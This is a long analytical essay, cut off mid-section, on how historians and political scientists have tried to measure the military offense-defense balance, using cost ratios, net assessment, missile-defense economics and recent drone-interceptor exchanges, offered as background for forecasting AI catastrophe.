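# Historical Indicators of the Military Offense-Defense Balance and Their Use in Forecasting AI Catastrophe

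## What the offense-defense balance is and what would count as measuring it

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for sides of given resources and skill. The idea comes from the study of international relations, where scholars use it to explain wars, arms races and alliances. They generally expect war to be more likely when attack has the advantage, and cooperation to be more likely when defense does. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that the balance has rarely changed, and they count this as evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Their argument depends on being able to tell from the historical record when the balance changed, which is difficult.

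### Jervis's two questions

The modern discussion starts with political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, the problem that a state arming for its own safety often makes its neighbors less safe. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked it among the most influential articles on international relations of the previous 25 years. For Jervis, offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

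He then separated two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

The cost of defense relative to offense affects whether an arms race settles down. When defense is cheaper, each reaction is smaller than the one that provoked it, and the race dies out. Jervis made this argument without numbers, but an example shows how it works. Suppose fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If one side adds $100 million of arms, the other restores its security with $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and total spending levels off at $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20 instead, the steps are $100 million, $120 million, $144 million,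 and they keep growing.

Whether it is better to attack first or wait matters in a crisis. In 1914 leaders on both sides believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so both armies rushed to attack. The navies prepared to defend, because everyone knew how dangerous submarines, mines and coastal fortifications were to an attacking fleet. The generals were badly wrong about the war on land, where trenches and machine guns gave defense an enormous advantage. States act on the balance they believe exists, so a measure based on their behavior may reflect a mistaken belief rather than the actual balance.

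### Rival definitions

Later authors never agreed on a definition. The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and found writers using the same phrase for the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann revisited the question in 1998 and defined the balance as what the attacker must spend to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent.

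The same weapon can be defensive under one of these definitions and offensive under another. Judged by their characteristics, the anti-aircraft missiles of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war were defensive, since they had to wait for enemy planes to come within reach. Judged by the ease of taking territory, they were offensive, because Egypt could not have attacked Israel without air defenses covering the battlefield.

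*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) sorted versions of the theory into four groups. Lynn-Jones was then editor of *International Security*, which had published much of the debate. In the narrowest version, close to Jervis's, technology alone sets the balance. The balance then has a single value for the whole international system at any given time, because new weapons spread quickly between states. Cannon shifted it toward offense by making castles cheaper to attack. If tanks favor offense, cheaper tanks would shift it further.

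Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is more likely when conquest is easy. He included in the balance nearly everything that makes conquest easy, including technology, doctrine, troop deployments, geography, the popularity of regimes, alliances and the behavior of neutral states. Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance only between two possible opponents, with a separate value for each as the attacker. They count technology, geography, nationalism and how far captured resources can pay for the conquest. Measuring the balance this way is a kind of net assessment, an analysis of whether one side's forces could carry out a given mission against the other's. The military analyst Stephen Biddle attributed the balance to how well armies use their forces.

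The widest definition explains war best and is the hardest to measure. Richard Betts called it a "gross megavariable" that mixes the offense-defense balance with relative power. Adding up so many factors can also hide errors. Lynn-Jones gives an example from before the Second World War, when Germany exaggerated how far diplomacy favored offense and other powers exaggerated how far military conditions favored defense. Van Evera let these errors cancel and coded beliefs in those years as close to reality, although nearly all of them were mistaken.

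Lynn-Jones advised scholars to choose the definition that suits their question rather than look for a single right one. A claim about how a new technology changes everyone's security at once needs something like the narrow definition, which leaves out geography, alliances and politics. Those factors affect who wins, but a forecaster who includes them can no longer isolate the technology's effect.

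### Power, skill and the first move

The balance of power compares the resources of two sides, while Lynn-Jones describes the offense-defense balance as how easily a state can turn resources into a threat. The balance of power can decide a war regardless of the offense-defense balance. A state with ten times its neighbor's army may overrun the neighbor even if each attacking soldier is less effective than each defending one, so a long list of conquests may show only that strong states had weak neighbors.

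Military skill is harder to separate out. In 1940 German tanks drove through the Ardennes and France fell within weeks. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought that a properly concentrated French armored reserve could have cut off the German thrust and turned it into a disaster. If he was right, the outcome reflected French generalship as much as any advantage tanks gave to offense.

Biddle generalized the point. On modern battlefields, he argued, attackers succeed when they:

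- mass their forces at one point,
- conceal and disperse their troops,
- suppress the defenders' fire, and
- exploit a breakthrough quickly.

Defenders help attackers by deploying too shallowly or keeping no mobile reserve. Biddle took the offense-defense balance to be a matter of how well each side uses its forces in this sense. Many scholars at a 2000 conference on the subject replied that his theory, whatever its merits, was about something else, and Lynn-Jones suggested that skill belongs in a measure of each state's power. Glaser and Kaufmann calculate the balance as if both states chose the best forces and strategies open to them. That assumption works in theory, but the outcomes of historical wars also reflect the mistakes states made.

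First-move advantage is what a state gains by striking before its opponent. Jervis included it in the balance, under his timing question, but Glaser and Kaufmann excluded it, which seems right. Two states with unprotected missiles each have a strong reason to fire first even if neither could invade the other, so an incentive to strike early is poor evidence that conquest is easy.

### Why authors speak of shifts

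Most authors describe shifts in the balance toward offense or defense rather than its absolute level. Part of the reason is that defending is almost always easier than attacking, so an absolute scale would show defense with the advantage in nearly every period of history. Van Evera accepts that defense has this advantage, and uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is fairly easy.

Any absolute figure also depends on arbitrary choices. Lynn-Jones compares the balance to inflation and to the fuel economy of cars. People understand what inflation is, but the consumer price index tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy, and it misses changes in quality. Governments still use it because tracking the same basket over time gives some idea of the trend.

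He imagined an equivalent for war. Each year the US Army would stage battles at its training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed budget to spend on troops and any conventional weapons at current prices, and would choose the tactics. The attacking commander would get the same freedom but a growing budget, and the two would fight repeatedly until the attacker won a set share of the battles. The attacker's final budget would be the measure, and a higher figure would indicate a stronger defense.

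Only the change in this figure means much. Suppose a defender has $100 million, and an attacker needs $300 million to win 70 percent of the battles or $400 million to win 90 percent. The attacker's budget is three times the defender's at one threshold and four times at the other, and neither ratio is the true value. If a new weapon lets the attacker win at the same rates with $240 million and $320 million, the ratio falls by 20 percent at both thresholds, a shift toward offense. Real results might not match exactly across thresholds, but they would be more likely to match on the direction of the change than on the level.

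Researchers cannot test historical armies, such as those of 1650, in field exercises. For practical purposes, Lynn-Jones therefore asked the looser question of whether existing technology makes it relatively easy for a state to conquer another of roughly equal strength.

### Nuclear weapons

For most of history, a state had to defeat another's army before it could destroy its population. With nuclear weapons, a state can destroy an opponent's cities while the opponent's army is still intact. Whether these weapons favor offense therefore depends on what offense means. They gave offense a greater advantage than it had ever had if it means destruction, but they strengthened defense if offense means taking and keeping territory, because a state that conquers a nuclear-armed opponent is likely to be destroyed in retaliation.

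Jervis accepted that defense in the ordinary sense had become impossible and called the result a triumph of deterrence. For his purposes it was equivalent to a world in which defense dominates, because a state that can retaliate after any attack is fairly secure at low cost, and its opponent can be equally secure at the same time. By his figures, the United States spent less than one percent of its national product in the late 1970s on deterring a direct attack. The usual labels for weapons also reverse. Submarine missiles aimed at cities become defensive, since using them makes sense only as retaliation, while a shield over a state's own cities becomes offensive, since it would let that state attack without fear of retaliation.

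Most proponents of the theory followed Jervis in classifying the nuclear revolution as defense-dominant, and Lynn-Jones calls it probably the best real example of something close to defense dominance. Betts disputed the classification. The predicted effects appeared only partly. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war, but they also ran a vigorous arms race that should have been unnecessary in a defense-dominant world. Adams (2003), in *Attack and conquer*, treated deterrence as a separate category and wrote of an "offense-defense-deterrence" balance.

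Anyone forecasting catastrophe has to decide whether to measure how easy conquest is or how much damage an attack could do. A measure based on conquest would count the hydrogen bomb as a gain for security. Perhaps it was one in most years, but the measure would not reflect how much more destructive the worst year could now be.

### Selection effects and endogenous responses

Even a historian with the right definition and a complete list of wars can draw the wrong conclusion, because the list contains only the wars that someone chose to fight. This selection effect can completely hide a shift in the balance.

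Suppose that in five pairs of states, the potential attacker's chances of winning a war are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 percent. Attackers go to war only if their chance is at least 60 percent, and defenders give in without a fight if it is above 85 percent. Two wars follow, and attackers win such wars 70 percent of the time on average. A new technology then raises every attacker's chance by ten percentage points, to 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90 percent. The defender facing a 90 percent chance of defeat gives in, so there are again two wars, now at 60 and 70 percent, and the attackers' average success rate falls to 65 percent. Attack has become easier in every pair, yet the number of wars is the same and attackers do slightly worse in them.

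States also respond to shifts in the balance, and their responses can hide a shift or reverse its direction. Jervis noted that easily attacked borders tend to be unstable, and that states expand or shrink until their borders reach mountains, rivers or other obstacles. Conquest then slows even though weapons have not changed. In the 1930s Germany wanted to overturn the status quo and expected defense to be strong, so it put money and attention into finding a way around strong defenses, which helped produce the blitzkrieg.

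*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defense has a large advantage, a small arsenal is enough to deter, which is the best case for both states. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick, small and less destructive. The worst case lies in between, where states must arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that do break out are larger, longer and more destructive. States' welfare therefore falls and then rises as offensive advantage grows.

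If arms burdens and the destructiveness of war peak when the balance is intermediate, the same level of either can occur at two very different balances, and a fall in either could mean that defense got stronger or that offense did. This result comes from a model, which Trager illustrates with cases including the Warring States periods in China and Japan and the Mongol invasions of the Middle East, and it may not hold everywhere. Even so, it means that a decline in military spending or in the destructiveness of war can't be read as a shift toward defense without further evidence.

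### The indicators and five tests

Scholars have used seven main kinds of evidence to follow the balance through history:

- Cost ratios compare what an attacker must spend with what the defender has spent.
- Battle records give the ratio of attacking to defending forces, the losses on each side and the ground gained.
- Historians' verdicts, which Levy surveyed, give expert opinion on which eras favored attack.
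- Territorial changes show how much land states took by force.
- The frequency and length of wars matter because easy conquest should make wars more common and shorter.
- War deaths show how destructive the fighting was.
- Fortification and military spending show what states thought was worth paying for.

An indicator that passed all of the following tests would settle most arguments about the balance.

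1. Tracking: does the indicator move with the offense-defense balance, and not with power or skill?
2. Independence: is it independent of the effects that the balance is supposed to predict?
3. Comparability: does it mean the same thing in different centuries?
4. Selection: does it survive the selection effect?
5. Timeliness: can it detect a shift within a useful time?

It is easy to overlook that a measure of the offense-defense balance must be independent of the wars it is used to explain. If a historian concludes from a run of wars that attack must have been easy, and then explains the wars by the ease of attack, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Critics made the same complaint about Van Evera's definition, which includes so many causes of war that his main prediction is nearly true by definition.

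Any indicator that covers several centuries may not be comparable over time, because the same factor could favor offense in one period and defense in another. Popular regimes, one item in Van Evera's list, helped offense before about 1800 because they could raise large armies and fight aggressive wars. Afterwards they helped defense because their people could organize guerrilla resistance to a conqueror.

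Timeliness matters most to a forecaster, and the military record is discouraging. The quick German victories that ended in 1871 persuaded Europeans that attackers had the advantage, a belief that was not corrected until 1914. After the 1973 war, the first analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defender's advantage. Closer study cast doubt on that, and five years after the war Jervis still found no firm judgment possible. Biddle's measure has the same weakness, because it is hard to know how well an army uses its forces until it has fought.

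The annual battle at Fort Irwin would do well on most of these tests. It holds resources and skill roughly steady, it doesn't depend on anyone's decision to start a war, and it could show a shift within a year. But it leaves out nuclear weapons, which Lynn-Jones excluded because they might give the defender an absolute advantage, and it would provide no data from before the first exercise.

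## Cost ratios between attacker and defender

The most direct way to put a number on the offense-defense balance is to compare what each side has to pay. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, built their definition on this comparison. If the defender has invested X, and the attacker must invest Y to take territory, then:

balance = Y / X

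A higher ratio of attacker cost to defender cost favors defense. A fall from 3 to 2 is a shift toward offense, even though attacking still costs twice as much as defending. In 1998, Van Evera suggested nearly the same measure, the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest.

### What the ratio depends on

To calculate Y, the cost of the forces an attacker needs, an analyst must first specify the attacker's goal and the losses it will accept to achieve it. An attacker willing to lose 200,000 soldiers can manage with a smaller army than one that will give up after losing 20,000, because it can keep attacking for longer. X, the cost of the defender's forces, and Y include only the price of forces, not the lives lost, so Glaser and Kaufmann hold constant the losses an attacker will accept. Otherwise, a government that cared little about its soldiers would appear to have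 better offensive technology.

The ratio depends just as much on the attacker's territorial goal. Conquering a whole country usually takes longer supply lines and a bigger army than seizing a border province, so the ratio tends to rise with the attacker's ambition. It can also fall if the defender can hold a mountain pass with a small force but has too few people to guard everything behind it. Analysts who consider only one goal can miss an easier one. A critic in Military Strategy Magazine faulted the political scientist John Mearsheimer's work on NATO's defenses in the 1980s for this. Mearsheimer assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only if it was sure of success without a long war of attrition. The critic replied that he had overlooked opportunistic land grabs, which NATO was poorly prepared to repel.

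Glaser and Kaufmann also apply the ratio to whole wars rather than single battles. The familiar rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for each defender applies to a battle at one point on the front, where an attacker with no overall advantage can often reach that ratio by concentrating its forces. Winning that battle may not win the war. In the spring of 1918, German offensives broke through Allied lines and took more ground than either side had gained in the west for years, but they exhausted the German army, and Germany lost the war that autumn.

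Finally, the cost ratio is specific to a dyad, a particular pair of states. In 1940 Germany could reach France by land but had to cross the Channel to reach Britain, so its ratio against each was very different. To estimate a new technology's overall effect on the ratio, an analyst would have to estimate the change in many dyads and then decide how to weight them.

In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda applied this framework to drones in a possible war over Taiwan, using cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment as their four indicators. They concluded that drones can help Taiwan's defense, but only if Taiwan buys them at a good price, keeps producing them, adapts its doctrine and can deal with Chinese countermeasures. The advantage is hard to express as one number because it depends on so many conditions.

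### A worked example

Suppose North has spent $20 billion on its forces, South has spent $10 billion, and North would need forces worth $25 billion to take South's border province. The balance with North as the attacker is 25/10, or 2.5. North's power relative to South is 20/10, or 2. Dividing power by the balance gives 2/2.5 = 0.8. Since this is less than 1, North does not have large enough forces to take the province.

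Now suppose a new weapon cuts the forces North needs to $18 billion. The balance falls to 1.8, power divided by the balance rises to about 1.1, and North can take the province. But it could also have got there without any new weapon. If North's economy grows and it raises its spending to $30 billion, its power is 3, the balance is still 2.5, and the result is 1.2. A historian who sees only that the province changed hands can't tell these two stories apart, and the offense-defense balance moved in just one of them. (The sharp cutoff at 1 is a simplification. A contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning, would make the change gradual.)

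South might attack too. If North's border runs across open plains, South might need only $16 billion to take land that North defends with $20 billion, so the balance with South as the attacker would be 0.8. Glaser and Kaufmann multiply the balances for the two directions to get a compound balance, which here is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.

The product determines whether both states can be safe at once. South is safe while North spends less than 2.5 times as much as South. North is safe while South spends less than 0.8 times as much as North, that is, while North spends more than 1.25 times as much as South. Both are therefore safe if North's budget is between 1.25 and 2.5 times South's. The top of that range is twice the bottom, and this ratio of 2 is the compound balance.

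If new weapons lower the two balances to 1.8 and 0.5, the compound balance drops to 0.9. North must then spend more than twice as much as South to be safe, but South is safe only if North spends less than 1.8 times as much. No pair of budgets makes both states safe, so each has a reason to keep building. This is the endless arms race that Jervis described. The arithmetic assumes that the same forces can attack and defend. Fixed fortifications can't be used to attack, so a state can make itself safer by buying them without threatening its neighbor.

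### Optimal play and the fall of France

Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both states make the best choices open to them. Without this assumption, a blunder by the defender would lower Y and look like a change in technology.

Germany conquered France in six weeks in 1940 without having more tanks than its opponents. Glaser and Kaufmann attribute this success to military skill. Germany understood how to use armored forces, and its opponents did not yet know how to use or stop them, so the outcome reflects the difference in skill between the armies as well as the weapons they had. Taken at face value, the campaign would put Y/X at about 1 or less, and many people concluded at the time that tanks and aircraft had given attackers a huge advantage.

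On this view, the fighting of 1943–45 is better evidence, because by then Germany's enemies had learned armored warfare and the difference in skill was smaller. Attacking became much harder. At Kursk in July 1943, German armor ran into deep belts of Soviet mines and anti-tank guns and stopped within two weeks. The Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944 with control of the air and more of almost everything, and still took about seven weeks to break out. The Soviet Union won enormous offensives in these years, but generally with many more soldiers, tanks and guns than the Germans facing it.

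I find this only partly persuasive, because 1943–45 differed from 1940 in other ways. Mines and anti-tank guns were more plentiful, and Germany was short of fuel and fighting on several fronts. We also risk calling anything that technology doesn't explain "skill," which would protect any estimate of the balance from contrary evidence. Comparing two periods of the same war is a reasonable safeguard, since the skill explanation then at least requires the skill gap to have closed when the results changed.

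Assuming optimal play also makes a cost ratio less useful for forecasting, because one side is most likely to understand a new weapon better than the other in the years just after it appears. A ratio calculated for two equally competent opponents might have been accurate for the fighting in 1944 but not for the German invasion of France in 1940.

### Can net assessment measure it?

Glaser and Kaufmann propose finding Y through net assessment, which military planners already do. In principle, the procedure is like Lynn-Jones's imagined exercise at Fort Irwin, but with a model instead of battles. The analyst adds to the attacker's forces until the attack succeeds, and Y is the total cost of the attacker's forces at that point.

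Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, modeled a Cold War attack on NATO in central Europe by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. As attackers push into a defender's line, the front bends and gets longer, so the defender needs more troops to cover it while also losing troops. Posen compared the forces NATO would need with the forces it would have left, under different assumptions about losses, speed of advance and air support. The Pact had an advantage of about 1.2 to 1, and he judged that NATO had a good chance of preventing a breakthrough.

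If Posen was right, the Pact needed more than 1.2 times NATO's forces to break through, so 1.2 is a lower bound on the balance. To find the actual value, he would have had to keep adding Pact divisions to the model until NATO's line gave way. He would also have had to convert forces into money, since 1.2 times the forces may not cost 1.2 times as much. A Congressional Budget Office study, *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988), came closer to doing both. It combined force ratios and a dynamic model of combat with the total cost of several ways to improve NATO's ground forces.

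Critics object that wars are too uncertain for this to work. Tanks can be counted in a model, but the outcome of a war may depend on surprise, weather, morale or whether an alliance holds together. Before the 1991 Gulf War, forecasters knew a great deal about the equipment on both sides, yet published forecasts of American deaths ran into the thousands. Iraqi forces killed fewer than 200 Americans, so the forecasts were too high by a factor of ten or more.

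Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics exaggerate the difficulty of measuring the balance. They argue that it is no harder than net assessment in general, which governments and independent analysts do regularly, and that the theory needs only rough values. Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged their article and Van Evera's in *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters in *International Security*, and Glaser, Kaufmann and Van Evera replied.

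The reply works best for shifts in the balance, because a model's errors before and after a new weapon appears may largely cancel out. It works much less well when nobody has used the weapon in war. Posen could choose plausible loss rates from tank battles in the Second World War and the Middle East, but for an untested weapon the analyst has to guess them, and the guess largely determines the answer.

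Net assessment avoids the selection effect, because analysts can study wars that never happened, as Posen did. It also separates the balance from power and skill, at least in theory. But Glaser and Kaufmann offer a definition and a method, not a series of historical values. An analyst who wanted to know whether the balance changed between 1650 and 1850 would have to model wars at both dates, using much worse records than Posen had.

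### Missile defense in the 1960s

Governments have more often used a simpler number, the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of its counter. In the same order as Y/X, it is what the attacker pays for a missile divided by what the defender pays to stop it. Both prices are available from budgets, so calculating the ratio doesn't require modeling a war.

The ratio of attacker's to defender's costs became important when the United States considered defending its cities against Soviet nuclear missiles. An early plan, the Nike-Zeus system of 1959, called for 120 batteries of about 50 interceptors each across 35 defended areas. It would have cost $13 billion to $14 billion, or a little over $2 million per interceptor, including radars and construction. The Army planned to fire three interceptors at each incoming missile, so stopping one would have cost nearly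 $7 million.

Even that figure was too favorable to the defender. The plan had about 6,000 interceptors, enough on paper for 2,000 incoming missiles. Divided evenly among the 35 areas, each would have had about 170, enough for 57 missiles. A defender has to position its interceptors years before the attacker chooses where to concentrate, so an attacker could have aimed 60 missiles at one city and used up all the interceptors around it while those elsewhere sat idle.

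In December 1966 Robert McNamara explained this problem in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* and advised against using the successor system, Nike-X, to protect cities from a large Soviet attack. Nike-X had faster radars, and its new long-range interceptor would have let neighboring batteries cover for one another. McNamara's main argument was that the Soviet Union would build more missiles to make up for the defense, leaving the United States no safer for the money it had spent. The Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American cities in retaliation, just as the United States wanted to be able to destroy Soviet ones.

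McNamara's figures for the opposite case, an American attack on Soviet defenses, also favor the attacker. He estimated that a full Soviet system would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years developing decoys and other devices to get its missiles through, and he believed that it already had the technology to counter any defense the Soviet Union was likely to build. The amounts are not directly comparable, because the $1.2 billion covered development but not production. Still, production costs would have had to be very high to close the gap.

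Unit price estimates depended on how many missiles analysts counted. McNamara put the Soviet Galosh interceptor at a minimum of $15 million per missile, including its share of the radars and launch sites. Counting two spare missiles for each launcher lowered the figure to about $6 million per missile, although he doubted that crews could reload fast enough for the spares to matter in a single attack.

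The value of missile defense also depended on the opponent. McNamara thought a limited system, costing about $4 billion to build and $200 million a year to run, might be worth having against China. He estimated that it could keep American deaths below two million if China had 75 missiles, and might prevent them altogether if China had no more than 25. Similar technology looked hopeless against the Soviet Union, mostly because China could afford far fewer missiles. The ratio of missile to interceptor prices does not capture this difference because it leaves out the countries' relative resources.

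The Joint Chiefs of Staff also disagreed with McNamara about the Soviet Union. They wanted to defend 25 cities and told Johnson that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives in a nuclear war. Most people would accept an unfavorable cost ratio to save that many lives, so the disagreement was really about whether the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to kill those people anyway.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

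The argument returned after President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a new defense against ballistic missiles, in 1983. In *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a White House directive on how officials should describe the program, he called it a search for cost-effective defenses. Earlier that year, the arms negotiator Paul Nitze had set stricter conditions. A defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding defense had to be cheaper than adding enough offense to overcome it.

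Nitze's last condition compares the cost of adding more defense with the cost of offsetting it, while Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio compares the total cost of a successful attack with the total cost of defense. If a defender has spent $50 billion and an attacker needs $150 billion to overcome that defense, the ratio is 3, which favors the defender. But if the attacker can offset the next $1 billion of defense with $500 million, further spending helps the attacker, and the defender should stop there. Nitze's condition is therefore the better guide to whether a new defense will start an arms race, and it is closer to Jervis's question about offsetting an opponent's dollar.

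Estimates of what it would cost to defeat the American strategic defense program varied widely. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics expected, so the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose the program. The same paper quotes a Soviet claim that highly efficient countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system, which would make the defense 50 to 100 times as expensive as defeating it. Both sides were estimating costs for a system that did not yet exist, and both had an interest in the result.

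Costlow later argued in *A Curious Criterion* (2022) that critics give cost-effectiveness at the margin far too much weight and apply it only to missile defense. He has a point about whether a particular defense is worth buying, since a rich country may sensibly pay more than its opponent does, especially if the opponent is poor. But a willingness to pay more does not make defense cheaper relative to offense, and a measure of the balance has to capture that relative cost.

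### Drones and interceptors

Cheap drones have made the same comparison popular again. When Yemen's Houthi movement attacked ships in the Red Sea, news reports noted that the US Navy was shooting down $2,000 drones with $2 million missiles. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, by Wes Rumbaugh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained that defenders tend to pay more because an interceptor has to find and hit a small, fast-moving target, while a missile aimed at a building only has to reach it. On average, American defensive missiles cost about twice as much as offensive ones.

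The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel produced similar headlines. *„Пуцају из топа на врапце”* ("Shooting sparrows with a cannon", 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија, compared a $20,000 Iranian drone with the $4 million missile that shot it down. In September, analysts working from videos estimated that US forces in Jordan had fired about half a billion dollars' worth of Patriot interceptors in one night, according to РБК-Україна's *Пів мільярда на Patriot за одну ніч* (2026). At $4 million each, that would be about 125 missiles.

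Defenders have looked for cheaper counters. Russia attacks Ukraine with large numbers of Iranian-designed drones, and Ukraine has turned to small interceptor drones that ram them or explode next to them. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen, 2026) describes a race in the United States, India and elsewhere to build such interceptors for about $5,000.

| Attacker's weapon | Defender's counter | Attacker's price divided by defender's |
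|---|---|---|
| Houthi drone, $2,000 | Naval interceptor missile, $2 million | 0.001 |
| Iranian drone, $20,000 | Interceptor missile, $4 million | 0.005 |
| Iranian drone, $20,000 | Interceptor drone, $5,000 | 4 |

Replacing the $4 million missile with a $5,000 drone raises the ratio 800-fold, from an enormous advantage for the attacker to a solid one for the defender, but conquest did not become 800 times harder over the same period. An indicator that responds within months could give forecasters early warning, but much of the change here occurred because armies had been using the wrong interceptor.

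Even the price of a single weapon can be hard to establish. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer writing for the Modern War Institute, gave $9 million for the Navy's SM-3 interceptor, while Small Wars Journal reported $28.7 million. The SM-3 comes in several versions, which may explain the difference. An analyst who used the higher figure instead of the lower one could triple the estimated cost of defense.

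### What unit prices leave out

These comparisons leave out hit rates. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at $20,000 each, and the defender fires two interceptors at every drone. If each interceptor has an independent 70 percent chance of hitting, both miss 9 percent of the time, so nine drones get through on average. The attacker has paid $2 million for nine hits, or about $220,000 per hit, eleven times the price of a drone. The defender's 200 interceptors cost $800 million if they are Patriots and $1 million if they are interceptor drones. The interceptor drones are much the better choice if they hit as often as Patriots.

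Only expensive systems can stop ballistic missiles, which travel at several kilometers per second, so cheap defenses against drones don't make this threat less expensive to counter. In October 2024, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night. Mitchell calculated that if 10 percent had reached Israeli cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded there. Only a handful got through, some because Israel chose to let less dangerous missiles land to save interceptors.

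Cost ratios also leave out the value of the target. Mitchell argues that the price of an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents, and that $4 million or $9 million is little to pay to protect a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. Rumbaugh makes a similar argument about the Red Sea, where the ships under American protection carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. Choosing a cheaper defense can also be dangerous. The destroyer USS *Gravely* once shot down a cruise missile with rapid-fire gun rounds, which probably cost less than the missile, but the missile was already within a mile of the ship.

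A $4 million interceptor with an 80 percent chance of preventing $10 million of damage prevents $8 million of damage on average, so it is worth firing however cheap the drone was. But the defender may run out of interceptors, and an attacker who can afford one more drone after that can still hit the target. Rumbaugh accepts this, writing that air defenses give the defender time to find another way of ending the threat.

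How much time a defender has depends on its interceptor stockpile, which prices also leave out. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that, by late July 2026, CSIS analysts estimated the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock. It had 234 to 278 interceptors for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at high altitude, down from 452. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, found that the defense had been largely successful, though some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases. He warned that low stocks might force commanders to take more risks in deciding what to let through. Crissy (2026), in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, linked a pause in the fighting to the shortage.

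More money can't quickly rebuild interceptor stocks. Army Times (2026) reported that the US Army awarded Lockheed Martin an interceptor contract worth up to $58.6 billion that month. That is more than the $37.5 billion the Pentagon expected the whole war to cost by the end of September, excluding damage to bases, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war to cost US $37.5B by end of September* (2026). Yet CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will need three years or more to recover. Radars may be even scarcer than interceptors. Small Wars Journal pointed out that THAAD had 13 of them, and that losing a few would make many of its interceptors useless. During a war, a defender is therefore limited by what it can have ready in time, however much it spends.

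The defender can also reduce the number of attacks by striking the launchers. Iranian launches fell sharply by the end of the war's first week, according to CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, so US forces needed fewer interceptors. After the first few days, US forces also switched largely from long-range missiles, at $2.6 million each, to bombs with guidance kits, at about $100,000 each. The first six days had cost $11.3 billion, more than a third of a later Pentagon estimate of $29 billion for the war. Projecting spending from those days forward would have badly overestimated the cost of continuing.

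Perhaps most seriously, cost-exchange ratios leave out territory. They count whoever launched the drone or missile as the "attacker". But the United States and Israel were attacking Iran, and American interceptors protected the bases that supported the campaign. Cheaper interceptors would therefore have made an offensive war easier to sustain, much as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did in 1973. These air exchanges don't show what it would have cost either side to take and hold the other's land, which Y is supposed to measure.

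In ground warfare, a cost ratio that favors the attacking weapon can accompany a stronger defense. Small drones costing a few hundred dollars have destroyed armored vehicles worth millions in Ukraine. Those vehicles are often trying to advance, and the drones belong to the side trying to stop them, so these strikes make territory harder to take. Cogan and Panda expect drones to help Taiwan in a similar way, by raising a Chinese invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. A forecaster who relied on drone prices would conclude that attack was getting easier in both places, when it may be getting harder for an army that has to cross open ground or the Taiwan Strait.

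## Force ratios, losses and ground gained in battle

Troops are easier to count than costs, and chroniclers recorded them long before governments kept usable budgets. In his 1984 review, Levy suggested measuring the balance by the smallest force ratio (attacking troops divided by defending troops) with which an attacker can overcome an enemy holding fixed positions. A higher minimum means a stronger defense. This measure is similar to Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, but it uses troops instead of money and applies to a battle instead of a war.

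Levy saw two ways to estimate the minimum force ratio an attacker needs. A researcher can collect many battles and look for the ratio at which attackers begin to win, or read war plans to see how many troops general staffs thought an attack would take. War plans avoid the selection effect in battle data, since staffs also plan attacks that nobody launches. But they record what planners believed, and European planners before 1914 badly underestimated the defense. Most later studies have used battles.

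### The three-to-one rule

The best-known estimate of Levy's minimum is three to one. Soldiers have repeated this rule perhaps since the American Civil War, but nobody has found an original statement of it, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and the 3-1 Rule* (2016). It is therefore unclear whether the ratio counts men, weapons or firepower, and whether it makes success possible, likely or certain.

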